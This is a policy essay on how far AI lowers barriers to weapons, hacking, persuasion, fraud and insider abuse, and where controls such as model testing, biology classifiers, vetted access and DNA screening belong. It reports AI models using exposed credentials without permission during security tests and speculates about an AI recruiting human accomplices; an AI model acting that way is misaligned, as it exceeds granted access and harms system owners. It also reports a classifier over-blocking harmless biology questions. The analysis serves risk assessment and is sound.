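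The AI that goes into a weapon isn't especially scarce. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that people overestimate how much computing power a dangerous system needs. It cites Ukraine's army, which makes large-scale use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on modest computing hardware. It also argues that suitable data and efficient methods can matter more than the newest chips. This suggests even more strongly that physical hardware is the real constraint, since a country at war can copy a small model onto any number of drones but has to build each drone.

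Limits on materials and access may not constrain an army or an established armed group very much. They have money, workshops and test ranges, and software may be what they lack. Someone starting with nothing would still have most of the work to do, even with free software.

### Breaking into computers

Computer intrusion needs almost no materials beyond a computer and a connection, and the software under attack may run on thousands of other machines. If knowledge were the main limit on attackers, AI should make the most difference here.

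AI's hacking abilities have grown quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in three of its ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier network, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

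| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still do this about one time in 20. Even so, AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

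Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the test. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models extra access at the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the mistake can't explain the difference between the models, although it might explain some of their success.

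The absence of defenders probably matters most. If a security team had a one in ten chance each hour of spotting and stopping an intruder (an invented figure), an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would go unstopped about 1% of the time. The figure is 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 57% for its fastest, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. Defenders would therefore have made a large difference to these results, but they will make less difference as models get faster. An attacker could also try many networks, because computing costs $168 a run, which hardly limits anyone.

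The condition about safeguards may not hold for long. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the leading models in its cyber tests. It has since found smaller gaps, but warns that these don't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. People who run these models themselves can remove the safeguards, and no company monitors their requests.

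Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation, including attacks on real software and hardware, that found clearer limits on the model's skill. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so what people find difficult is only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite.

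### What attackers have done with it

Anthropic concludes from the attacks it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The humans still picked the targets and looked through what they had stolen, but in most of the operations AI carried out or coordinated much of the work in between. None of the attackers used Anthropic's most powerful models.

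Notable cases like these don't show what the average attacker can do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on who the user was, how much the model had contributed and how much damage was possible. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

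The users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. This fits the claim that attackers need less skill than they used to, but doesn't prove it, because the score measures how worrying an account looked to Anthropic, not whether an attack worked. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users wanted help with preparation, and far fewer used the model for work inside a network they had already entered.

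Outside AI companies, evidence that attacks had increased came later than evidence of what AI could do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

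AI-assisted attacks can rise without an equal rise in total attacks, since people who would have attacked anyway may have switched to better tools. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacks without them. In its view, AI adds speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point earlier that month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes him blaming "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long".

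If that is right, many organisations were safe only because attackers didn't have time for them. A small firm with an old, unpatched system may have gone years without trouble because no competent person thought it was worth a week's work. AI is removing the need for that skilled labour. Once an attack costs a few hundred dollars and takes none of a skilled person's time, the firm loses its protection, even though no one has discovered anything new.

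Some limits on harm remain after criminals break into a computer system. They still have to turn stolen data into money by finding a victim who will pay or a buyer who trusts them. Most intrusions also cause losses of money and privacy rather than deaths, though an attack on a hospital or a power company can do worse.

### Persuasion

Producing persuasive text is now nearly free, and the experiments on how well it works are unusually large. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and a control group showed how much opinions would have changed without it.

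The conversations shifted people's views by several points on a 100-point scale, more than a short written message did. Extra training in persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and telling the model which strategy to use raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added little. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims and got more of them wrong.

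These are large effects by the standards of political campaigning, but the participants were paid to take part. Outside an experiment, the persuader first has to get people to listen. If 1% of voters talk to a chatbot that moves their opinions by nine points, the average opinion across all voters moves by 0.09 points. Much of that would fade within weeks, and the other side can use a chatbot too.

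In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting voters to take part, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The saving is modest because the arguments were never the expensive part. They also judged that traditional methods were still much easier to scale up.

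Bengio and colleagues likewise find that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, but that researchers have rarely tested this in realistic conditions. Recognising AI doesn't seem to protect people much. Labelling content as AI-written hasn't proved effective against manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived as others. People's main protection is that they are busy and already trust some sources more than others.

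A company or government that already has an audience doesn't face this limit. If millions of people consult the same chatbot every day and trust it, whoever controls it has the attention a campaign would have to buy. The experiments provide little evidence about influence that builds up over months of ordinary use.

### Fraud

Fraud uses many of the same abilities as political persuasion, but the need to reach an audience limits it much less. A fraudster may make a lot of money by persuading one person in 10,000, a rate at which a political campaign would fail. Bengio and colleagues think AI has very likely contributed to the recent growth in deceptive messages and faked identities.

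Trust is still scarce, but fraudsters mostly get it by impersonating people who have already earned it, and AI is good at this. Moving the money is a firmer limit, because banks can delay or refuse a payment and the receiving account is in someone's name. One awkward question from a bank to its customer may therefore prevent more harm than a better way of recognising AI-written messages.

### Access that is not knowledge

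In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, by losing more than £800 million. Plenty of people understood his trades, but his job in Singapore let him both make trades and oversee the office that recorded them. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner, killing the 149 other people on board. Many thousands of people know how to fly that kind of plane, but his job gave him access to the controls.

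Knowledge can't replace an insider's access. Bruce Ivins is another example, if the FBI was right that he mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. A chatbot might have matched some of what he knew about anthrax, but it couldn't have given a stranger his access to an army laboratory.

Credentials, such as passwords and keys, are much easier to transfer. A digital credential is just information, so anyone with a copy can use it, and the owner may not notice that a copy exists. AI systems have already used credentials without permission. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials, which requires no stolen identity or accomplice.

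Legal authority is at the other extreme, because other people have to grant it and can take it back. An AI could forge a judge's order, but the forgery would work only until somebody checked with the court.

AI could in principle get any of these through people, as human criminals do. The persuasion trials suggest it would be fairly good at the conversation. But it is much easier to change a stranger's opinion on taxes than to persuade a guard to risk prison. Scale also helps less here. If one person in 1,000 would agree to help with something plainly criminal, and one in ten would report the approach (both figures are invented), someone who keeps asking has only about a 1% chance of getting a yes before being reported. Asking faster doesn't improve those odds, because the reports come faster too.

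That calculation is too reassuring in two ways. The authorities may ignore a report, and people who don't realise they are helping a criminal have no reason to make one. The second problem is much older than AI. Most of Biopreparat's scientists knew only a small, innocent-looking part of its plan.

An AI system with access to a funded account could buy computing power, ordinary equipment and people's time. Anything the law controls is much harder to buy, because the seller has to want the money more than they fear the consequences. Large or unusual payments also leave records that investigators can follow.

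Organisations are deliberately giving AI systems access. An assistant that handles a company's email or maintains its software needs some of the credentials an employee in the same job would have. It is already an insider and doesn't have to persuade anyone to give it access. How much harm it could do depends on what the company lets it reach, much as the damage at Barings depended on the bank letting one man oversee his own records.

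### The kinds of harm compared

| Kind of harm | What stays scarce when knowledge is plentiful | How firmly this limits harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material and the plants that make it | Very firmly for individuals and groups, less for states |
| Chemical weapons | Controlled ingredients in quantity, production, delivery | Fairly firmly for mass killing, less for small attacks |
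| Biological weapons | Equipment, some regulated materials, practical skill | Disputed, and weakest for people with a laboratory |
| Conventional weapons | Hardware and the chance to test it | Firmly for newcomers, weakly for armies and armed groups |
| Computer intrusion | Time before defenders notice, and skill against the best-protected targets | Weakly, and less each year |
| Mass persuasion | Attention and trust | Fairly firmly, except for those who already have an audience |
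| Fraud | Trust, and a way to collect the money | Weakly, because a few victims are enough |
| Abuse of an insider's position | The position itself | Firmly for outsiders, hardly at all for the insider |

Limits on materials and access are mostly stronger where one success could do more damage. Nuclear weapons, which destroy the most at once, require fissile material that is hard to get. The limits are weaker for computer intrusion and fraud, which AI makes easiest, but the victims usually lose money or privacy. Biological weapons are an exception, because a disease that spreads could kill more people than a nuclear bomb, yet the materials are far easier to get and harder to count. The argument that AI's help matters little because attackers will lack materials is therefore strong for nuclear weapons, but for epidemics it relies on the limit that experts dispute most.

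## Where controls should be placed

Governments can try to strengthen that disputed limit, restrict the AI models, or prepare for attacks that nobody prevents. Halving the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success would halve the expected harm. If the chances of passing each stage multiply, halving any one of them does the same. A control could therefore go almost anywhere in the chain, and the best place is wherever it stops the most attackers with the least burden on everyone else. In the bottleneck model, however, a control helps only if it makes the scarcest ingredient scarcer or makes another ingredient even scarcer than that one.

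Which controls people favour depends on what they think is scarce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks expertise and organisation are scarce, so she wants policies that disrupt how a weapons programme builds them. If SecureBio is right that people can learn basic laboratory skills in only weeks, governments can't rely on those skills being scarce and have to focus more on what AI tells people and what people can buy. The view that AI could in principle match any human ability is a reason to distrust any rule that assumes a human skill will stay scarce, but it doesn't favour a particular control today.

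### Testing models before release

A government that learns early what a new model can do has time to warn those who would have to deal with its misuse. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) oppose strong restrictions on AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they think good testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

Good tests are slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, one of whom pointed out that the research shaping policy that year was published in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. Written tests are quick but give little evidence of what users can do, and a laboratory trial like Active Site's can take more than a year. A developer could run the written test before release and the trial afterwards,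 and agree in advance that it may tighten or loosen the safeguards based on the trial's result. The Federation proposes a permanent team to measure uplift quickly and track how it changes.

Testing also stops nobody by itself. It only matters if someone has decided beforehand which result would delay a release or change its terms.

### Anthropic's limits on biology questions

In 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education develop weapons. In its September 2026 misuse report, the company said it could no longer rule out meaningful help to skilled people either.

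Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published a month earlier, reports that the company's assessments show Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". This is a stronger claim than a loss of assurance, but neither measures how much further a trained scientist would get with the model's help.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a question, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers it instead. The company knew the classifier would flag many harmless questions, but says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The launch drew an immediate backlash from researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

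In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the questions blocked at launch, probably more than four in five, were ones Anthropic now considers safe to answer. The original classifier had blocked patients asking about test results and students asking about cells, who were not its intended targets.

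Fable 5 still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company's own examples show why this is a loss. People who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. The loss is hard to measure because patients can't tell whether a treatment arrived two years late or was always going to take that long.

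The limits do seem to change what some people can get. Anthropic reports that its classifiers confined one researcher's work on a dangerous virus to its weakest models. In another case, it banned an operator's accounts, but the operator returned within days. Safeguards are also ineffective on open-weight models because users can remove them.

Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that an international group of more than 100 scientists has suggested placing controls earlier, on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train models. This could also limit open-weight models, since editing a model's files cannot restore knowledge the model never learned. However, the controls would have to be in place before the data became public, and vaccine researchers often need the same data.

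### Access for vetted scientists

After its five cases, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, because classifiers can't reliably detect a skilled user's intent. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company is setting up such a programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants.

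OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for biologists, in April 2026, at first only for approved companies in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved people in a secure setting. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. American university laboratories can apply through a separate academic plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

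Vetting works partly by making the group of users small enough to watch. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 10,000 of a million users. If a company admitted only 20,000 vetted scientists, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 200. One investigator spending an hour on each could check them all in five weeks.

Vetting is much less useful against insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked for a respectable government laboratory and would probably have passed. Vetting also lets a company decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. A large drug company can easily document its security, but a small laboratory in a poor country may do equally valuable work and have nobody to fill in the forms. Vetting therefore still hinders some legitimate research, and it most affects the scientists with the fewest alternatives.

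### Screening DNA orders

A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. Screening is appealing because it happens when a design on a computer is about to become a physical thing. It works whether the design came from an AI model, a textbook or the customer's own work, and most customers never notice it. It also makes sense under any of the views about skill, which may explain its wide support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of a letter calling for compulsory screening, along with companies that make synthetic DNA.

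Voluntary nucleic acid screening began after scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system since then as a series of reactions by companies and the government. The latest step was a national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline.

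The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes new U.S. rules for buying synthetic DNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

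The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover people who work without federal money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. This gap matters because the lone attacker people worry about is unlikely to have federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier.

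Funding is another weakness. NIST has to write the standards, test the software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, but the government has given it little extra money for this work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also objects that DNA synthesis isn't the only way to obtain or alter a dangerous organism. She thinks screening is necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

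### Export controls and inspections

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls don't have to block every purchase to be useful. A programme that can't buy everything from one good supplier has to collect equipment from many, and the pieces may not work together. Its scientists then have to do extra research to make them fit, which exposes gaps in their knowledge. She therefore recommends helping countries with weak export controls to strengthen them.

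Her argument fits her account of the Soviet anthrax plant, where staff spent years adapting a procedure to their own site. But AI could weaken the argument if chatbots get good at adapting procedures to odd equipment, because a mismatched laboratory would then be less of a handicap. Anthropic's Moscow case also suggests that AI can do much of a buyer's paperwork. Export controls hinder honest scientists too, since a hospital laboratory may need the same machine and wait months for a licence.

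She also wants inspectors for the Biological Weapons Convention, though again she doesn't expect them to catch many people in the act. She says that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the threat of a visit by inspectors or police could make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents and stocks. Moving is particularly damaging to work with living organisms. In an invented example, a programme needs three undisturbed years, and the threat of inspection disrupts one year in four. Only about 42% of such programmes would get their three years at the first attempt, even if the inspectors never found anything.

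Sceptics reply that a visit to a biological site proves very little, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look alike. Inspectors might clear a guilty country or learn an innocent company's trade secrets. The United States gave reasons like these when it rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, after years of negotiation. Her argument addresses the first worry better than the second, because a visit can disrupt weapons work without proving anything, but it would also disrupt an innocent vaccine factory.

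### Which rules bind in late 2026

The European Union has the strictest law on models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, but they don't need its approval to release a model. Britain has no comparable law, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. American federal law doesn't require testing before release either, though California has a transparency law for the largest developers.

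The United States has gone furthest in controlling DNA orders. Britain asked suppliers in 2024 to screen orders, but its guidance has no legal force. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), but the law can't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.

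| Control | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | Voluntary under federal law | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Screening DNA orders | Compulsory for federally funded research, fully from October 2027 | Guidance only | Proposed |
| Exporting sensitive biological equipment | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
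| Holding the most dangerous pathogens | Registration needed | Notification needed | Depends on the country |
| Making biological weapons | Banned, with no treaty inspectors | Banned, with no treaty inspectors | Banned, with no treaty inspectors |

These differences may matter less than they appear, because the DNA trade is international. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. This incentive would be strongest for suppliers that sell to federally funded laboratories and would hardly affect firms with no American customers.

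### Resilience, and what a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments rely too much on keeping dangerous abilities out of people's hands. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and even then enforcement took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Engineers everywhere know the main techniques, and open-weight models trail the leading ones by months. To keep an ability scarce, a government would therefore have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, and then do the same for the next powerful technology.

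They would rather put the effort into resilience, by which they mean society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and know-how after getting advice from a chatbot, so governments can set up defences at those later steps now. These defences also work against attackers who never use AI.

Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for training a leading model, which takes thousands of them, but not for copying one. Once a single developer has released an open-weight model, anyone can download it.

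Kapoor and Narayanan are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. By their account, he agrees that AI is affecting jobs slowly, like other technologies, but thinks its risks are different because it gains abilities that even its developers didn't expect. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he doesn't specify which regulations.

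Thompson's proposals are vague, but there is a good argument for his side. Guarding the later steps requires knowing what they are. If a model helps with a route that nobody had considered, DNA screening may be in the wrong place, whereas a limit on the model would cover that route too. This argument works only while the limit holds, so open-weight models remain a problem for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples are mixed. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. But they admit that early internet worms "completely upset" the balance for a while, and that government action might have reduced the damage. Software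 is also the easiest thing to defend in this way, because a company can send a fix to a million computers overnight, which nobody can do with a vaccine.

The dispute is partly about words. Kapoor and Narayanan count DNA screening and the tracking of dangerous materials as resilience, but both measures keep something dangerous out of most people's hands, which is what nonproliferation normally means. Kapoor and Narayanan also object that nonproliferation relies on one chokepoint, but so would DNA screening if governments did nothing else. Both sides want to restrict access to something, and they disagree about whether it should be the model or the material. The vaccines and hospitals that Gronvall discusses are resilience in the stricter sense, since they reduce the harm once an attack has happened.

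The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Based on AISI's 2025 cyber tests, a restriction might give defenders about eight months before open-weight models catch up. If defenders need two years to prepare for a new ability, and start when the developer first tests it, an eight-month restriction cuts their exposure from 24 months to 16. In biology, an eight-month delay to the gain that GovAI equated to 12,000 expected deaths a year would avoid about 8,000 expected deaths. It would also delay any good the model would do by eight months.

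Eight months is therefore worth having. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for the milder measures, but they object to using extreme measures to get it. They judge whether a measure is extreme by whether it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who did nothing wrong, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification it needs. A short delay for testing does fairly well on these tests, and a permanent ban on open-weight models does badly.

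The American government went further than testing in mid-2026, when it put export controls on Fable 5 and then lifted them. In *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, Graham Turner describes Anthropic preparing to restore global access. The episode supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that governments can restrict a model quickly and without a new law. It is also slight evidence against their fear that such powers only grow, since the government gave this one up.

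Their plan also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the American government's record on it "underwhelming". Months of delay are no use if nobody prepares during them. But if governments can't manage resilience, an imperfect restriction may be the only protection available.

Funded defences can also fail. The American BioWatch programme, which monitors city air for biological agents, often raised the alarm over microbes that occur there naturally. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these false alarms undermined trust in the system. Some resilience projects now use AI. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers GPT-Rosalind to people working on disease surveillance, preparedness and treatments, which gives defenders the model before everyone else has something similar.

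### Which control could stop whom

The table assumes that each control works about as well as its supporters could reasonably hope.

| Control | Novice | Trained scientist | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Indirectly, by prompting safeguards | Indirectly, but most tests say less about this group | Hardly, since it can run its own models |
| Safeguards on models | Could stop many, because they depend on AI for most of the answers | Could slow some, who still have weaker models and their own training | Little, for the same reason as testing |
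| Vetted access | Could keep nearly all from the best models, since no institution vouches for them | Stops those without a good affiliation, but not an insider | Could exclude its known institutes |
| DNA screening | Could stop many, who can't explain the order | Less, because the order looks normal, though it leaves a record | Little, if it can make its own DNA |
| Export controls | Little, because they seldom import specialised equipment | Little, because the laboratory already has it | Could delay it, by forcing it to combine ill-matched equipment |
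| Treaty inspections | None, because inspectors visit facilities | Only in a place that inspectors visit | Could disrupt it, even without finding proof |
| Vaccines, hospitals and surveillance | Stop nobody, but reduce the harm | The same | The same, unless it prepares for those defences |

Controls are weakest against trained scientists. Model safeguards and DNA screening mostly stop novices, and treaties mostly affect states. Yet people with partial training may gain the most from AI. Colleagues and managers who know what the laboratory is supposed to be doing are best placed to notice a scientist's misuse.

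A July 2026 American policy on high-risk research moves some responsibility to researchers, institutions and funders. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on its principles: some research is too risky to do at all, everyone in biomedical research must assess risks, and all three groups will be accountable for reporting them. Oversight like this takes up honest scientists' time. It also depends on colleagues being willing to report each other, and won't help where the institution itself is the problem.

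The Federation's experts wanted several layers of defence because no single one is enough. How much each layer adds depends on whether it stops people the others miss. If safeguards, screening and a laboratory's own checks each stopped half of all attempts independently, one attempt in eight would get through. If all three stopped the same half, the other half would still get through. Layers aimed at novices partly overlap in this way, so the next million dollars would probably do more good if spent on the middle column of the table than on the first.

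### When a bottleneck weakens

A rule that relies on something being scarce should name it, so that people can notice when it stops being scarce. Anthropic did something similar. Each time it stopped assuming that its models were too weak to help a particular group, it changed what it blocked. But the company made these decisions itself. A government could require developers to state such assumptions publicly before a release.

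The American DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants a new law to require one every two years. If open-weight models catch up within eight months, today's restricted abilities could be freely available years before a four-yearly review. A fixed date is still useful because officials may otherwise forget to review the policy, but certain events should trigger an earlier review.

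One such event would be a laboratory trial in which beginners with AI did much better than beginners without it. The rule also has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. Active Site's trial, for example, could not rule out that AI doubled a beginner's chance of finishing, or that AI reduced it. After that trial, a rule that tightened safeguards unless a doubling was ruled out would have tightened them, while a rule that required proof of improvement would have left them unchanged. Choosing between these rules means deciding who should bear the risk of being wrong.

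Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would put the burden of proof on those who want to regulate. She asks for studies of what scientists can and can't do with AI in real laboratories, and says that policies based on worst cases have produced expensive programmes that didn't work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may happen first.

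Regulators don't need to be sure before acting. If a regulator thought there was a 10% chance that AI had produced the gain GovAI described, the expected loss would still be about 1,200 deaths a year. That could justify a measure that imposes little burden, like DNA screening, but perhaps not one that seriously slowed medical research. More burdensome rules should therefore require stronger evidence. Observing scientists at work, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes, would be most valuable before regulators decide on those rules.

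The trigger for a new control should depend on which bottleneck is weakening. If automated laboratories let customers run long experiments without manual skill, their operators should start checking customers as DNA suppliers do. A good trigger for these checks would be a demonstration in which untrained people completed harmless but difficult work through such a laboratory. If AI helps trained people adapt procedures to unfamiliar equipment, export controls will cause less delay, and inspections and laboratory oversight will matter more. Trials with trained scientists could test whether AI helps in this way.

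*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for DNA screening by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. Falling scores in those tests, perhaps because AI-designed sequences look less like known ones, would be a reason to change the screening method well before the next review.

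Rules should also be able to loosen. Once an open-weight model can do what a restricted model does, the restriction mainly hinders honest researchers, and a rule could end it then. But developers could abuse this, because each release may add little risk while the total keeps growing. Before lifting the restriction, a regulator would therefore have to compare the open-weight model with what people could do before any of the releases, as well as with last month's models, and require stronger defences at the later steps.
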